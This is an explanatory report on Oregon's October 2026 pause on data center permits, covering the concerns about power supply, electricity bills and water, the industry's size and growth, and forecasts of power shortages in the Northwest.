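# Power supply, electricity bills and water: the concerns behind Oregon's October 2026 pause on data center permits

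## What did Oregon pause in October 2026, and what reasons were given?

On October 9, 2026, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Data centers house the servers that people and companies use to store and process digital information. In *Understanding Oregon’s Data Center Industry*, Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira (2026) list banking records, cloud photo storage and web searches among the services that rely on them. They add that the industry is decades older than the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI), which has quickly increased demand for computing. The largest facilities, called hyperscale data centers, usually belong to a single company such as Amazon, Google or Meta.

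Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs power to run them and more power or water to cool them. Kotek and other supporters of a pause worry that the region may run short of power, that households may end up paying for what data centers need, and that the facilities may deplete or pollute local water.

### The October 9 order

Kotek gave the order in a letter to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) obtained the letter from the governor's office and reported in *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) that Kotek was responding to a DEQ update on its air permitting process. She directed Feldon to withhold air and water pollution permits for new and expanded data centers until July. She also told the agency to stop processing applications from cities and counties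 that want to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. Otherwise, a company could have sent its used cooling water to a city's treatment system and relied on the city's permit instead of its own.

Most large data centers need permits from DEQ. They need air permits mainly because operators keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails, and the engines emit nitrogen oxides and soot. In *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers*, a DEQ briefing for Kotek's advisory committee on data centers, Kucinski (2026) explained that the agency's water permits fall under the federal Clean Water Act and described its technical reviews to protect groundwater, which most Oregonians depend on for water.

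Kotek did not forbid construction, and cities and counties can still approve a site. But OPB explained that most hyperscale data centers cannot go ahead without air or water permits, whether the land is public or private, so reporters treated the pause on pollution permits as a pause on building. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), a story by the Oregon Capital Chronicle, drew the same conclusion. The phrase "de facto data center moratorium" comes from the headline of a trade-press report, DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

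The order covers only permits that DEQ has yet to issue, so companies that already have permits can presumably keep building and operating. Antony Sparrow, a DEQ spokesperson, told OPB that staff keep working on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage and then stop (*Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause*, 2026). An applicant whose draft is months from completion may therefore lose little time, while one whose draft is ready has to wait. Amazon's proposed hyperscale facility in Boardman, in eastern Oregon, seems to be in the second position. Its air permit was under review in October, and residents had already sent dozens of comments asking DEQ for an in-person hearing, according to a statement from the nonprofit Oregon Rural Action carried by The Corvallis Advocate.

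New York also used environmental permits in this way. Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that summer covering projects that use more than 50 megawatts of power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) describes the order in similar terms, as a pause on certain discretionary environmental approvals and not a blanket ban on construction.

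Kotek did not publicly announce her letter before the news came out. Oregon Rural Action, a La Grande group that campaigns on environmental and social issues in eastern Oregon, circulated it on October 13. In the sentence quoted by both OPB and the Capital Chronicle, Kotek wrote that she wanted time to "evaluate and digest recommendations forthcoming from the Advisory Committee" and to leave room for reforms that the legislature might take up, with her support, in 2027. That sentence does not mention power, bills or water. The pause's end date fits her stated purpose. The legislative session opens on January 19 and must end by late June unless lawmakers vote to extend it, because Oregon's constitution limits regular sessions in odd-numbered years to 160 days.

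The governor's authority to do this by letter is now being challenged in court. The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, which host data centers and want more of them, petitioned a circuit court on November 11 to make DEQ resume processing permits. According to OPB, their attorneys argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule, so the agency must still judge each application on its merits. Kotek had also repeatedly insisted that she could not impose a statewide moratorium without the legislature, which could help their case.

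### Who raised concerns about power, bills and water

Household bills came first. When Kotek convened the Data Center Advisory Committee in January 2026, she said that "Oregonians have made their concerns about rising utility bills clear," and that she expected the committee to protect affordable power and the state's water while helping the economy to grow. The statement is in the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*. Under the written charge, the State of Oregon's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026), dated January 27, the committee was to recommend ways to:

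- encourage siting decisions that create jobs and raise long-term revenue for rural communities;
- understand how data centers affect the state's climate, clean energy and natural resource goals;
- ensure that data centers have reliable energy "without burdening Oregon’s ratepayers", the customers who pay a utility's electricity prices;
- protect limited water resources, with agriculture and other local industries in mind;
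- identify the issues that a wider policy on siting would have to settle.

Attracting the industry was an aim from the start, alongside the resource concerns. The charge describes data centers as an "economic development opportunity" that Oregon should take strategic advantage of.

The committee has seven members. The co-chairs are Margaret Hoffmann, one of Oregon's members on the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, and Michael Jung, an energy and climate policy professional. The others are Dan Dorran, who chairs the Umatilla County commission; Greg Dotson of the University of Oregon; Bill Edmonds of the University of Portland; Tim Miller of Oregon Business for Climate; and Jean Wilson of the investment firm Sandbrook Capital. Going by these affiliations, nobody on the committee works for a data center company, a utility or a consumer advocate. Umatilla County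 later went to court against the pause.

The committee's charge called for a final report by October 2026, but in September the committee instead published a 20-page paper of "preliminary learnings and questions" and took public comments on it until October 24. The Capital Chronicle described this as a departure from a promised cost-benefit analysis, though the January charge calls only for information on potential impacts and does not mention a cost-benefit analysis. When Kotek wrote to Feldon, the committee had not yet made the recommendations she wanted time to digest. It delivered them on December 2, and they include detailed reporting of water use and a clean energy requirement, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026).

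Kotek had meant to wait for the committee before regulating, but that became harder over the summer. On July 2 she said that "Oregon needs to stop being a cheap date" for data centers. She was promoting a proposal by the state's largest utility to charge data centers more for electricity, according to *Oregon governor says state is a ‘cheap date’ for data centers* (VanderHart, 2026). She said the energy question had been "front and center", mentioned environmental issues around water, and asked whether local communities were getting a good deal on tax breaks, which then exceeded $400 million a year. She did not propose banning new data centers.

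On the same day, Oregon's two US senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, sent the committee a list of their constituents' concerns. Their letter, which Senator Wyden's office (2026) published, is the fullest early statement of the resource concerns. The senators wrote that rising electricity demand requires new generation and transmission lines, and that people feared added pressure on the hydropower system would further threaten endangered salmon. They cited reports from around the country of data centers raising energy costs, and continued worry in Oregon about utility shutoffs. They had also heard fears of water shortages for towns and farms, strain on wastewater systems, and data centers concentrating contaminants already in the water. They also wrote about noise, farmland, tribal rights and transparency.

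Wyden and Merkley made clear that they were passing on concerns. They gave one figure for resource use: a large data center can consume up to 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. They cited no source for this figure, which is an upper limit for large data centers in general, not a measurement from Oregon.

Local governments acted before the state did. In late July the Hillsboro City Council, in the Portland area's main technology hub, approved a 120-day moratorium on new data centers with a day's notice, according to VanderHart (2026) in *As Oregon cities buck data centers*. That same week, Kotek cancelled the sale of about 32 acres of state land for a proposed data center in Salem. Soon afterwards she backed local pauses and said, in a statement from the Oregon Governor's Office, that data center corporations were leaving "our environment, communities,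 and people to foot the bill." A late-July poll by the Portland firm DHM Research found that 71% of Oregonians viewed data centers negatively, according to Nanguneri (2026) in *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan*. In the same report, Kotek nonetheless said she thought Oregon should have data center growth over time, provided it got the questions about energy, water and wages right.

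Kotek's next step, on September 8, was to direct every state agency to stop work on requests to buy, lease or rent state property for a data center project, or to cross or use it under an easement or permit, unless the agency had already approved the request. This state-land pause runs through July 1, 2027, unless the governor's office or the legislature decides otherwise. In the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, she said that the companies wanted communities to take on "enormous demands" on water, energy and other resources, and that the state should not offer public land while it was still working out the effects. She did not quantify those demands. The state-land pause seems to have stopped very little. By mid-October, no state agency was considering a data center on state land, according to information from her office in The Corvallis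 Advocate.

Kotek announced the pause on state land at a rally outside the Capitol in Salem. The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026) reported that the organizers were a coalition of environmental, public health, farm and social advocacy groups, including Food & Water Watch, Columbia Riverkeeper and Oregon Rural Action. They wanted much more, and back the Responsible Data Center Development Act, a proposal from four Democratic lawmakers for a three-year halt to new large data centers. Kotek told the crowd that she supported a moratorium until Oregon could make sure that development happened "on our terms", but she did not endorse the three-year length. According to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026), she said of the state-land pause, "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law." The letter to DEQ followed a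 month later.

Kaleb Lay, policy director of Oregon Rural Action, told OPB that he hoped lawmakers would use the permit pause to regulate the industry's water and electricity use and its secrecy. In November the group released public records showing that nine local governments in Umatilla and Morrow counties had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. The records it highlighted included a 2017 email in which an Amazon representative declined to give the city of Hermiston wastewater data unless the city signed such an agreement. If such refusals were common, they would help explain why the debate over water has included so few figures.

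This happened during Kotek's reelection campaign against Christine Drazan, a Republican state senator. Drazan attacked Kotek's record of supporting data center tax breaks but opposed what she called an "arbitrary moratorium". Kotek won on November 3, and led by more than 8 percentage points with most votes counted, according to OPB's *‘I’m back to work’* (2026). She has since asked the legislature to pass a bill on data center oversight and standards within the first 60 days of the session.

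### Power, energy and the agencies involved

The concerns about electricity involve both power and energy. Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment, and utilities measure it in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount used over time, calculated as power multiplied by hours. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh). Announced capacity can be much higher than actual use, because a company may reserve 100 MW from its utility and draw much less, at least in the early years.

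A utility has to build for its peak load, the highest demand it must meet at any one time. If its customers draw 1,000 MW on average but 1,800 MW on the coldest morning of the year, it needs enough plants and lines for 1,800 MW, plus a reserve, even though much of that equipment stands idle on a mild day. A new data center with a steady 100 MW load raises both the average and the peak by about 100 MW. New homes and shops that used the same energy over a year, in the same uneven pattern as existing customers, would add 180 MW to the peak. A data center is therefore fairly easy to serve per unit of energy. It is hard to serve because it is large, can arrive quickly, and normally keeps drawing its full load through a cold snap, when everyone else needs the most.

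Who sets electricity rates in Oregon depends on the kind of utility. The Oregon Public Utility Commission (PUC) regulates the rates of the state's three investor-owned utilities, which are Portland General Electric (PGE), Pacific Power and Idaho Power. In July 2026 the PUC approved new PGE rates under the POWER Act, a 2025 state law on charging data centers for their own costs, and the Governor's Office welcomed the decision as protection for families and small businesses. Local boards, not the PUC, set rates for consumer-owned utilities, which are cooperatives, city utilities and people's utility districts. Wyden and Merkley acknowledged this limit when they credited the POWER Act with ensuring fairness for residential ratepayers "in some urban areas."

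Many of the local utilities rely on the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that sells power from the region's federal dams, mostly to consumer-owned utilities, and runs much of the Northwest's high-voltage transmission grid. Kotek has no authority over it.

DEQ, the agency she instructed, regulates pollution. It can refuse permits for generator exhaust or wastewater discharge, but it does not set electricity rates or decide which customers a utility connects. A separate agency, the Oregon Water Resources Department, grants the right to take water from a river or an aquifer.

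## How large is Oregon's data center industry, and how fast is it growing?

Oregon has 111 operating data centers with about 22.1 million square feet of building space, according to a September 2026 study by Wirkkala and colleagues at the Portland consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia. Another 32, with about 6.9 million square feet, were planned or under construction. No government database lists the state's data centers, so counts have to rely on commercial directories, permits and satellite images. The study, funded by the Lemelson Foundation, is the fullest inventory and used commercial data from S&P Global's 451 Research.

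Hyperscale data centers account for 67 of the 111 operating facilities and about 71% of the space. They average about 234,000 square feet each, or roughly four football fields. The rest are mostly smaller. Wholesale data centers lease large blocks of space and power to major tenants, while retail ones serve many small customers. Telecom sites, where networks connect to each other, are usually small. Developers also build "powered shells", which have electricity and basic infrastructure before anyone installs the computers.

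The mix of planned facilities is different, with wholesale facilities making up 19 of the 32 and about 68% of the planned space. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a wholesale building in Hillsboro could easily be full of Amazon's or Google's servers. The largest cloud companies lease about 60% of the space in shared data centers, according to Omelchuck's *Data Center Overview* (2026), a presentation to the governor's advisory committee by a retired director of the industry group Infrastructure Masons.

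### Why the counts differ

Other published totals range from 123 to 146. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) gives 142, and *Data centers in Oregon* (2026), by the energy project tracking company Cleanview, gives 146.

| Source | Date of data | Operating | Planned or under construction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wirkkala and colleagues | September 2026 | 111 | 32 | 143 |
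| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 115 | 27 | 142 |
| Omelchuck | February 2026 | not separated | not separated | 123 |
| Cleanview | November 2026 | 100 | 46 | 146 |

Some of the differences come from what each source includes. Pew Research Center and Omelchuck used the same directory, Data Center Map, in the same month, but their totals differ by 19. Pew's planned group includes "land banked" sites, where a company holds land for later. Omelchuck does not say in his slides whether his 123 includes planned sites. When Wirkkala and colleagues presented preliminary results to the committee on July 31, they gave a total of 144, although their two categories, 111 and 32, add up to 143. Both category counts are unchanged in the September report.

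The count also depends on the unit. Cleanview counts buildings, but some directories count facilities, which can be single rooms. Ten rooms in one building can be listed as ten data centers or as one. Cleanview also groups its 146 buildings into 44 campuses, so counting each site, such as Amazon's in Boardman, as one data center would give a much lower total.

Even an accurate count of data centers would be a poor measure of their demand for power or water, because they vary so much in size. In the July presentation, the average planned hyperscale facility had 47.6 MW of computing equipment, compared with 1.6 MW for a retail facility and 0.2 MW for a telecom site. Floor space is a better measure, though newer buildings fit more computing into each square foot.

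### Where the data centers are

Wirkkala and colleagues found that four counties hold about 81% of Oregon's operating data centers and more than 92% of the space. One is Washington County, which is west of Portland and includes Hillsboro. The other three are east of the Cascade mountains. Morrow and Umatilla counties are neighbors near the Columbia River, and Crook County, in the center of the state, includes Prineville.

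The list changes if counties are ranked by their number of data centers. Axios' *Oregon data center growth meets pushback from residents* (2026) named Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, among the top four instead of Crook County. Portland has many small network and telecom sites, while Crook County has a few very large buildings belonging to Meta and Apple.

| | Operating facilities | Operating space (million sq ft) | Planned facilities | Planned space (million sq ft) |
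| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Oregon | 41 | 6.32 | 23 | 5.05 |
| Eastern Oregon | 70 | 15.74 | 9 | 1.89 |

All of the operating hyperscale facilities in the S&P data are in eastern Oregon. Morrow and Umatilla counties have more than 50 data centers, and Amazon has driven most of the growth there, according to OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). Seven of the state's ten largest campuses by operating power capacity are Amazon's, in Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, according to Cleanview. The other three are Google's in The Dalles, Meta's in Prineville, and the developer QTS's in Hillsboro, which is the only one of the ten in western Oregon.

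Most of the planned space is in western Oregon. If developers complete everything on the list, western Oregon's space will grow by about 80% and eastern Oregon's by 12%. The eastern figure is probably too low, because the list can miss unannounced buildings on land where a company already operates. Two of the three largest projects under construction in November were Amazon campuses in Morrow and Umatilla counties, according to Cleanview.

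### Why companies came

Cheap electricity, generous property tax breaks and the lack of a sales tax made Oregon attractive to data center operators, News From The States reported in August 2026. The lack of a sales tax matters because a data center's servers can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and operators replace them every few years. Omelchuck adds low-carbon hydropower, plentiful land and good fiber-optic connections to Asia and the Pacific. He lists eight undersea cables across the Pacific that come ashore in Oregon or connect there, the oldest from 2000.

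The climate also helps, because a data center in a cool place can use outside air for cooling for much of the year instead of running chillers, which use a lot of energy. Prineville's mayor, Jason Beebe, named the local climate and tax incentives as key reasons companies chose his city, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Facilitator Summary* (2026).

The industry developed differently in the east and west of the state. Thompson and Lenoir (2026) explain in *Oregon Data Centers*, an analysis for S&P, that Hillsboro already had a dense electrical network because Intel had been expanding its chip factories in the area since about 1980. Data center developers could connect to a system that utilities had built for another power-intensive industry. In eastern and central Oregon, companies found towns that had lost their main employers. Prineville had lost its timber mills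 when Facebook, now Meta, arrived in about 2009, a date that Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Lead Oregon's $3.6 Billion in Projects Under Construction* takes from local media. Apple followed in 2013. Amazon has been building in Morrow County since about 2010, according to Barringer's *Thirsty for power and water, AI-crunching data centers sprout across the West*. The county's timber trade had withered by then, and its coal plant later closed.

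Data centers also tend to attract more data centers, since new ones can share the fiber, power lines, contractors and trained workers that the first ones brought. Omelchuck calls this "data gravity". Cleanview counts 17 data centers online in Oregon in 2016 and 100 in 2026. According to the July presentation by Wirkkala and colleagues, facilities that opened in 2021–2025 have, on average, more than three times the computing power of those that opened in 2010–2015.

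### How much electricity they use

In that presentation, Wirkkala and colleagues estimated that Oregon's data centers used 14.0 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 1.6 GW, and would use 24.8 TWh in 2030, an average of about 2.8 GW. They marked both annual totals as preliminary.

These are calculations, not meter readings. Data center companies often require utilities to keep their power use confidential, as Omelchuck told the committee, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) notes that comprehensive consumption statistics do not exist for the country either. The researchers instead estimated each facility's use from its equipment, in five steps. For a data center with 50 MW of computing equipment, the calculation could go like this:

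1. **Installed computing power.** Start with the power that the servers and other computing equipment could draw: 50 MW.
2. **Utilization.** Multiply by the share of that capacity in active use. At 80%, the equipment draws 40 MW.
3. **Cooling and other overhead.** Multiply by the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the facility's total energy divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20%, for a total of 48 MW.
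4. **Hours.** Multiply by 8,760 hours to get 420,480 megawatt-hours a year.
5. **Load factor.** Multiply by the ratio of average to maximum load, because demand varies over the day and the year. At 90%, the result is about 378,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.38 TWh, which is an average of 43 MW.

The 80%, 1.2 and 90% are illustrative. The July slides list installed power, utilization, PUE and opening dates among the S&P variables, and also unspecified "demand-conversion assumptions", which presumably include the load factor. The slides give no values for utilization or load factor, so an outsider cannot reproduce the 14.0 TWh figure.

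If the same facility used 60% of its equipment instead of 80%, its annual demand would fall by a quarter, to 0.28 TWh. PUE probably matters less than utilization in Oregon, because large cloud facilities that cool with outside air have a PUE of about 1.05 to 1.2, by Omelchuck's figures, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 for older multi-tenant buildings. He warns, however, that operators measure PUE in different places and at different times, with "frequent fudging". Even with a low PUE, a 50 MW data center uses far more electricity than a 5 MW one with a high PUE.

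Cleanview puts the operating capacity of each of Oregon's ten largest data center campuses at 200 MW or more, which adds up to at least 2 GW. Data centers rarely use their full capacity, so this rough check suggests that an average draw of 1.6 GW across the whole state is plausible.

### The share of Oregon's electricity

Wirkkala and colleagues charted the data centers' share of state electricity demand without printing the values, but it can be approximated from an older estimate. EPRI, a research institute that works closely with utilities, estimated in *Powering Intelligence* (2024) that Oregon's data centers used 6.4 TWh in 2023, or 11.4% of the state's electricity. That implies a state total of about 56 TWh. If the total was still near that level in 2025, the data centers' 14.0 TWh was roughly a quarter of it.

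The researchers' chart compares the data centers' projected use in 2030 with Oregon's total demand in 2025. With a total of 56 TWh, that gives about 44%. The true share would be lower because the data centers' growth also raises the total. If they added 10.8 TWh and other demand stayed the same, their share would be about 37%.

The 11.4% figure is still cited, for example by Barringer in 2025, but it is an estimate for 2023. The 2025 figure of 14.0 TWh already exceeds the 12.5 TWh that EPRI projected for 2030 in the accompanying scenario of 10% annual growth. However, some of the increase from 6.4 TWh in 2023 to 14.0 TWh in 2025 must reflect different methods. Real growth on that scale would have required increases of nearly 50% a year, while Thompson and Lenoir put the growth in Oregon's data center supply at an average of 29% a year between 2020 and 2025.

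A newer EPRI estimate is also lower. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, February 2026), an update of the 2024 study, reported that Virginia was the only state where data centers used more than 20% of the electricity. In its medium scenario, Oregon would pass that level by 2030. Its estimates of current use are for 2024, which explains part of the difference. If Oregon's data centers used 14.0 TWh in 2025, and that was 29% more than in 2024, they used about 10.9 TWh in 2024, or 19% of the state total. The two estimates are just about compatible, but a quarter seems to be at the high end.

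State sales statistics show the same trend. Between 2014 and 2024, electricity sales to homes rose 6%, while sales to commercial and industrial customers rose 39%, according to a presentation published by the Oregon Legislature. These figures don't show data centers' exact share, because the commercial and industrial group also includes every factory and shop.

### Oregon's place among the states

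Oregon ranked ninth by number of facilities in Pew Research Center's comparison, far behind Virginia (685) and Texas (466) and just ahead of Washington (135). It ranks much higher on measures of size. Omelchuck placed "Oregon or NW" second or third among US markets by operating load in 2025, though he added that Texas was building faster. The wording matters because some rankings treat the whole Northwest as one market, some separate Portland from eastern Oregon, and some include planned capacity. The real estate firm JLL's figure of 4,120 MW at the end of 2025, reported in The Registry's *Pacific Northwest’s 4,120 MW Data Center Footprint and Low Power Costs*, also covers the whole region.

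Oregon's data centers probably use a larger share of their state's electricity than those in any other state except Virginia. Oregon appears next to Virginia at the top of the state chart in Wilson's *Powering Data Centers* (2026), a set of EPRI slides from May. US data centers used about 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 14.0 TWh used by Oregon's data centers in 2025 is equal to about 7% of that 2024 total, while the state has little more than 1% of the country's people.

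### How certain the growth is

The Oregon Department of Energy describes the state's data center growth as some of the fastest in the country, but that pace may not continue. The increase from 14.0 to 24.8 TWh implies about 12% growth a year, while Thompson and Lenoir expect supply to grow by 7% a year over the next five years. They cite scarce land and power in Hillsboro, the loss of some tax breaks and growing public opposition, and say many large planned expansions show no sign of construction. At 7% a year, 14.0 TWh would become about 19.6 TWh by 2030.

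The two forecasts differ even though both come from analysts who use S&P's data. The estimate of 24.8 TWh probably depends on companies filling buildings they have already opened, which can let electricity use grow faster than supply for a while. Based on average sizes in the July presentation, the 8 hyperscale and 19 wholesale facilities in the pipeline would have about 950 MW of computing equipment. With cooling, they would draw about 1.1 GW if they ran at full capacity all year. The forecast increase is 1.2 GW, so even with the five planned powered shells, nearly the whole pipeline would have to open on time and run near full capacity, unless existing data centers also use more electricity.

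Data center projects are often delayed. In a May 2026 analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, an investment bank expected only 50–60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. The July estimate also does not account for Kotek's later permit pause.

AI could push demand up. In February 2026 Omelchuck knew of no data center in Oregon comparable to the giant AI campuses developers were building elsewhere, such as the 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Cleanview now lists one campus in Oregon with plans for 1 GW or more, though it does not separate AI from cloud computing. A 1 GW campus running at full capacity all year would use 8.8 TWh, most of the increase that Wirkkala and colleagues forecast for the entire state.

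## Can the Northwest's power grid supply the growth?

Oregon shares its power system with Washington, Idaho and Montana, so the supply for its data centers depends on dams, power plants and transmission lines across the region. The main danger is a cold spell of several days in a winter when the rivers are low. Consultants for the region's utilities and consultants for a nonprofit both found that the Northwest could run short of power in such a spell by 2030 unless it adds supply faster. They disagree about how large the shortage would be and how much of it data centers would cause.

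### Why the surplus disappeared

Dams generate roughly half of the region's electricity, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Draft Ninth Power Plan* (2026). For decades they produced more power than the Northwest needed. But engineers had developed most of the Columbia River's hydroelectric potential by the early 1970s, so further growth in supply has had to come from other sources.

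The dams' output also depends on rain and snow. In an average winter they produce about 15,500 average megawatts, according to *Resource Adequacy and the Energy Transition in the Pacific Northwest* (Olson, Burdick and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm E3. (One average megawatt is one megawatt produced or used continuously over the whole period.) In February 1993 they produced only 9,655. That was about 6,100 less than in a normal February, a gap nearly four times what all of Oregon's data centers draw today.

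Demand is growing faster than utilities expected. In 2022 their trade association, the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee (PNUCC), forecast growth of about 0.9% a year. That forecast has since risen to 3.2%, according to The Spokesman-Review. Data centers are one cause, along with population growth, air conditioning, electric vehicles and the switch from gas to electric heating.

Utilities are closing coal plants or converting them to gas, and most of what they add is wind and solar. Few of the new projects are in Oregon or Washington, partly because the transmission lines that would carry their power are full. BPA built most of its high-voltage network between the 1960s and the 1980s and has added little since. Nora Apter of the advocacy group Climate Solutions told lawmakers in written answers that Oregon had ranked 47th in the nation over the past decade for bringing new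 renewables onto the grid (Oregon Legislature, 2026).

Batteries can cover an evening peak, but a typical grid battery runs for only about four hours at full power. Olson and colleagues simulated a week with the temperatures of 1996 and the low rivers of 1993, and found a shortage that averaged 1,500 MW over 110 hours, or 165,000 megawatt-hours in total. Covering that shortage on one charge would take about 41 batteries that can each supply 1,000 MW for four hours. They could recharge during the week's other 58 hours, but only if the region had surplus power then, and it has little in a long cold spell.

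### The cold snap of January 2024

The region came close to a shortage of this kind between January 12 and 16, 2024. Olson and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. Before the cold arrived, dam operators cut output to save water, while fossil-fuel plants and imports made up the difference.
2. As temperatures fell, demand climbed and wind generation dropped.
3. Fossil-fuel plants ran continuously throughout the week.
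4. The dams ramped up to nearly their highest output of the year.
5. The region still needed heavy imports for several days, and more than half of them came from outside the Northwest over California's transmission lines.

The cold also shut down the Northwest's largest gas storage site, and utilities in Washington and Oregon asked customers to use less gas and electricity, according to Dailyfly's *Power Grid Regulator Says PNW in ‘Crosshairs’ for Potential Winter Blackouts*. The Western Power Pool, which coordinates the region's utilities, concluded that the event showed "how close the region is to a resource adequacy crisis." Resource adequacy means having enough generation to meet demand in nearly all conditions.

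Plants elsewhere in the West had spare power during the event. *Near-term winter resource adequacy challenges in the Pacific Northwest* (2026), by the Portland consulting firm Sylvan Energy Analytics, found that much of California's gas fleet went unused. Operating limits on the transmission lines from California held northward flows to about 3,800 MW, although the same lines carried about 5,500 MW south in a heat wave that September. Raising the northward limit would therefore have helped the Northwest more than building another plant in California.

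### How large the gap could be by 2030

Utilities cite the E3 study more often than any other. Twenty-two of them commissioned it, according to *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (Samayoa, 2026). It covers Oregon, Washington, Idaho, Montana and parts of Utah and Wyoming. The consultants simulated about 2,500 years of grid operation, combining temperatures from 1979–2022 with river flows from 1989–2018, and calculated how much capacity would limit shortages to one day in ten years. They counted only each plant's effective capacity, the share of its rated output that planners can rely on in the worst hours.

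| Effective capacity, MW | 2025 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for peak load and reserves | 49,245 | 57,195 |
| Existing plants, after retirements | 46,716 | 44,757 |
| Dependable imports | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +1,221 | −8,689 |
| Projects in development | none counted | 3,048 |
| Shortfall after those projects | none | −5,641 |

A shortfall in the table means that the risk of blackouts is higher than one day in ten years, not that blackouts are certain. By this measure, the region fell about 1,300 MW short in 2026. Olson and colleagues estimate that Oregon and Washington alone will be about 5,000 MW short in 2030, and that projects in development would cover less than half of that.

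Rising demand explains about 80% of the change between 2025 and 2030, and lost plants explain the rest. Olson and colleagues expected data centers, whose load is steady, to add about 1.9 GW to both average demand and peak load. That is 40% of the 4.8 GW rise they expected in average demand, but only roughly a quarter of the 7.1 GW rise in peak load, because heating, vehicles and cooling contribute more to the peak than to the average. On these figures, if data center growth stopped completely across the region, there would still be a gap of about 6.6 GW before any new projects opened.

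Sylvan Energy Analytics' review, commissioned by the nonprofit GridLab, gives data centers a larger role. The firm replayed the weather and river conditions of January 2024 with the demand and power plants expected in 2030, rather than simulating thousands of years. It allowed for up to 5,000 MW of imports, more than E3 did, and counted coal units that their owners plan to convert to gas. E3 treats those units as closed in its headline figure, and Sylvan estimates that this accounts for about 1.5 GW of E3's 8.7 GW.

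The firm then varied two things, the growth of data centers and the growth of everything else:

| Sylvan's scenario for 2030 | New data center demand (average GW) | Other growth per year | Gap after projects in development (GW) | Gap if new large loads shut down first (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to E3's forecast | 1.7 | 1.8% | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Baseline | 3.7 | 1.4% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Fewer data centers | 1.7 | 1.4% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
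| Slower electrification | 3.7 | 0.9% | 3.1 | 0 |
| Slow growth in both | 1.7 | 0.9% | 1.0 | 0 |

The top two rows have almost the same gap for different reasons. New data centers account for about a third of the gap in the version close to E3's forecast and three quarters in the baseline. Nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth, because PNUCC has not collected figures that clearly separate data centers from other growth. Sylvan estimated the split by extending past trends and attributing any acceleration in commercial and industrial demand to data centers, which could overstate their share. But electricity sales to Oregon homes have grown slowly over the past decade, so E3's forecast for heating and vehicles requires a sharp break from that trend.

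The studies also disagree about batteries. Olson and colleagues at E3 counted a new four-hour battery at about 6% of its rated power in 2030. Sylvan estimated that 332 MW of batteries that opened in 2024 would have reduced the need for other capacity by about 330 MW, nearly their full rating, although each further battery would add less. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies model the dams. In E3's model, operators could move only 5% of a week's water to a neighboring week, while in Sylvan's they could save water freely between the two critical weeks and coordinate its use with the batteries. Sylvan's approach may be too generous, since real operators don't know the weather two weeks ahead and have to protect fish.

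Both studies' sponsors have an interest in the subject. Utilities earn money or gain security from building plants, and GridLab exists to promote changes to the grid. Sylvan tested only one historical event and did not fully model the economics, but when it used E3's assumptions, its results broadly agreed with E3's. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

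### The forecasts published in 2026

Other planners also warn of shortages, though they disagree on the timing. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees grid reliability in the West, projects possible shortages from 2028, and shortages lasting up to five days by 2035, according to Capital Press' *Northwest facing power crunch in ‘all scenarios’* (2026). Its national counterpart, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, expects enough power for about three years, then a high risk of shortages by 2029, according to Chinook Observer's *Another report forecasts Northwest power shortage coming* (2026).

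PNUCC's 2026 forecast, released on April 27, shows demand rising by about 30% in ten years and a widening gap between supply and demand, the American Public Power Association reported. That matches the previous year's forecast. In that forecast, demand rose by 7,800 average megawatts to 31,600 by 2035, and winter peak load rose by about 9,100 MW, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council (2025). PNUCC compiles these totals from its members' own projections. If several utilities each hope to win the same data center, the total could count it more than once.

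The Council makes its own forecasts and discounts some of the announced projects. In its middle case, it assumes that data centers and other technology loads will keep arriving at the pace of the past four years or, in places with no such history, that 80% of the load utilities forecast will arrive. In its high case, it assumes that every announced project arrives on schedule. *Federal council recommends big push for more Northwest electricity generation* (Samayoa, 2026) reports that data centers are the largest source of near-term growth and that the region will need about 4 GW more for them by 2030.

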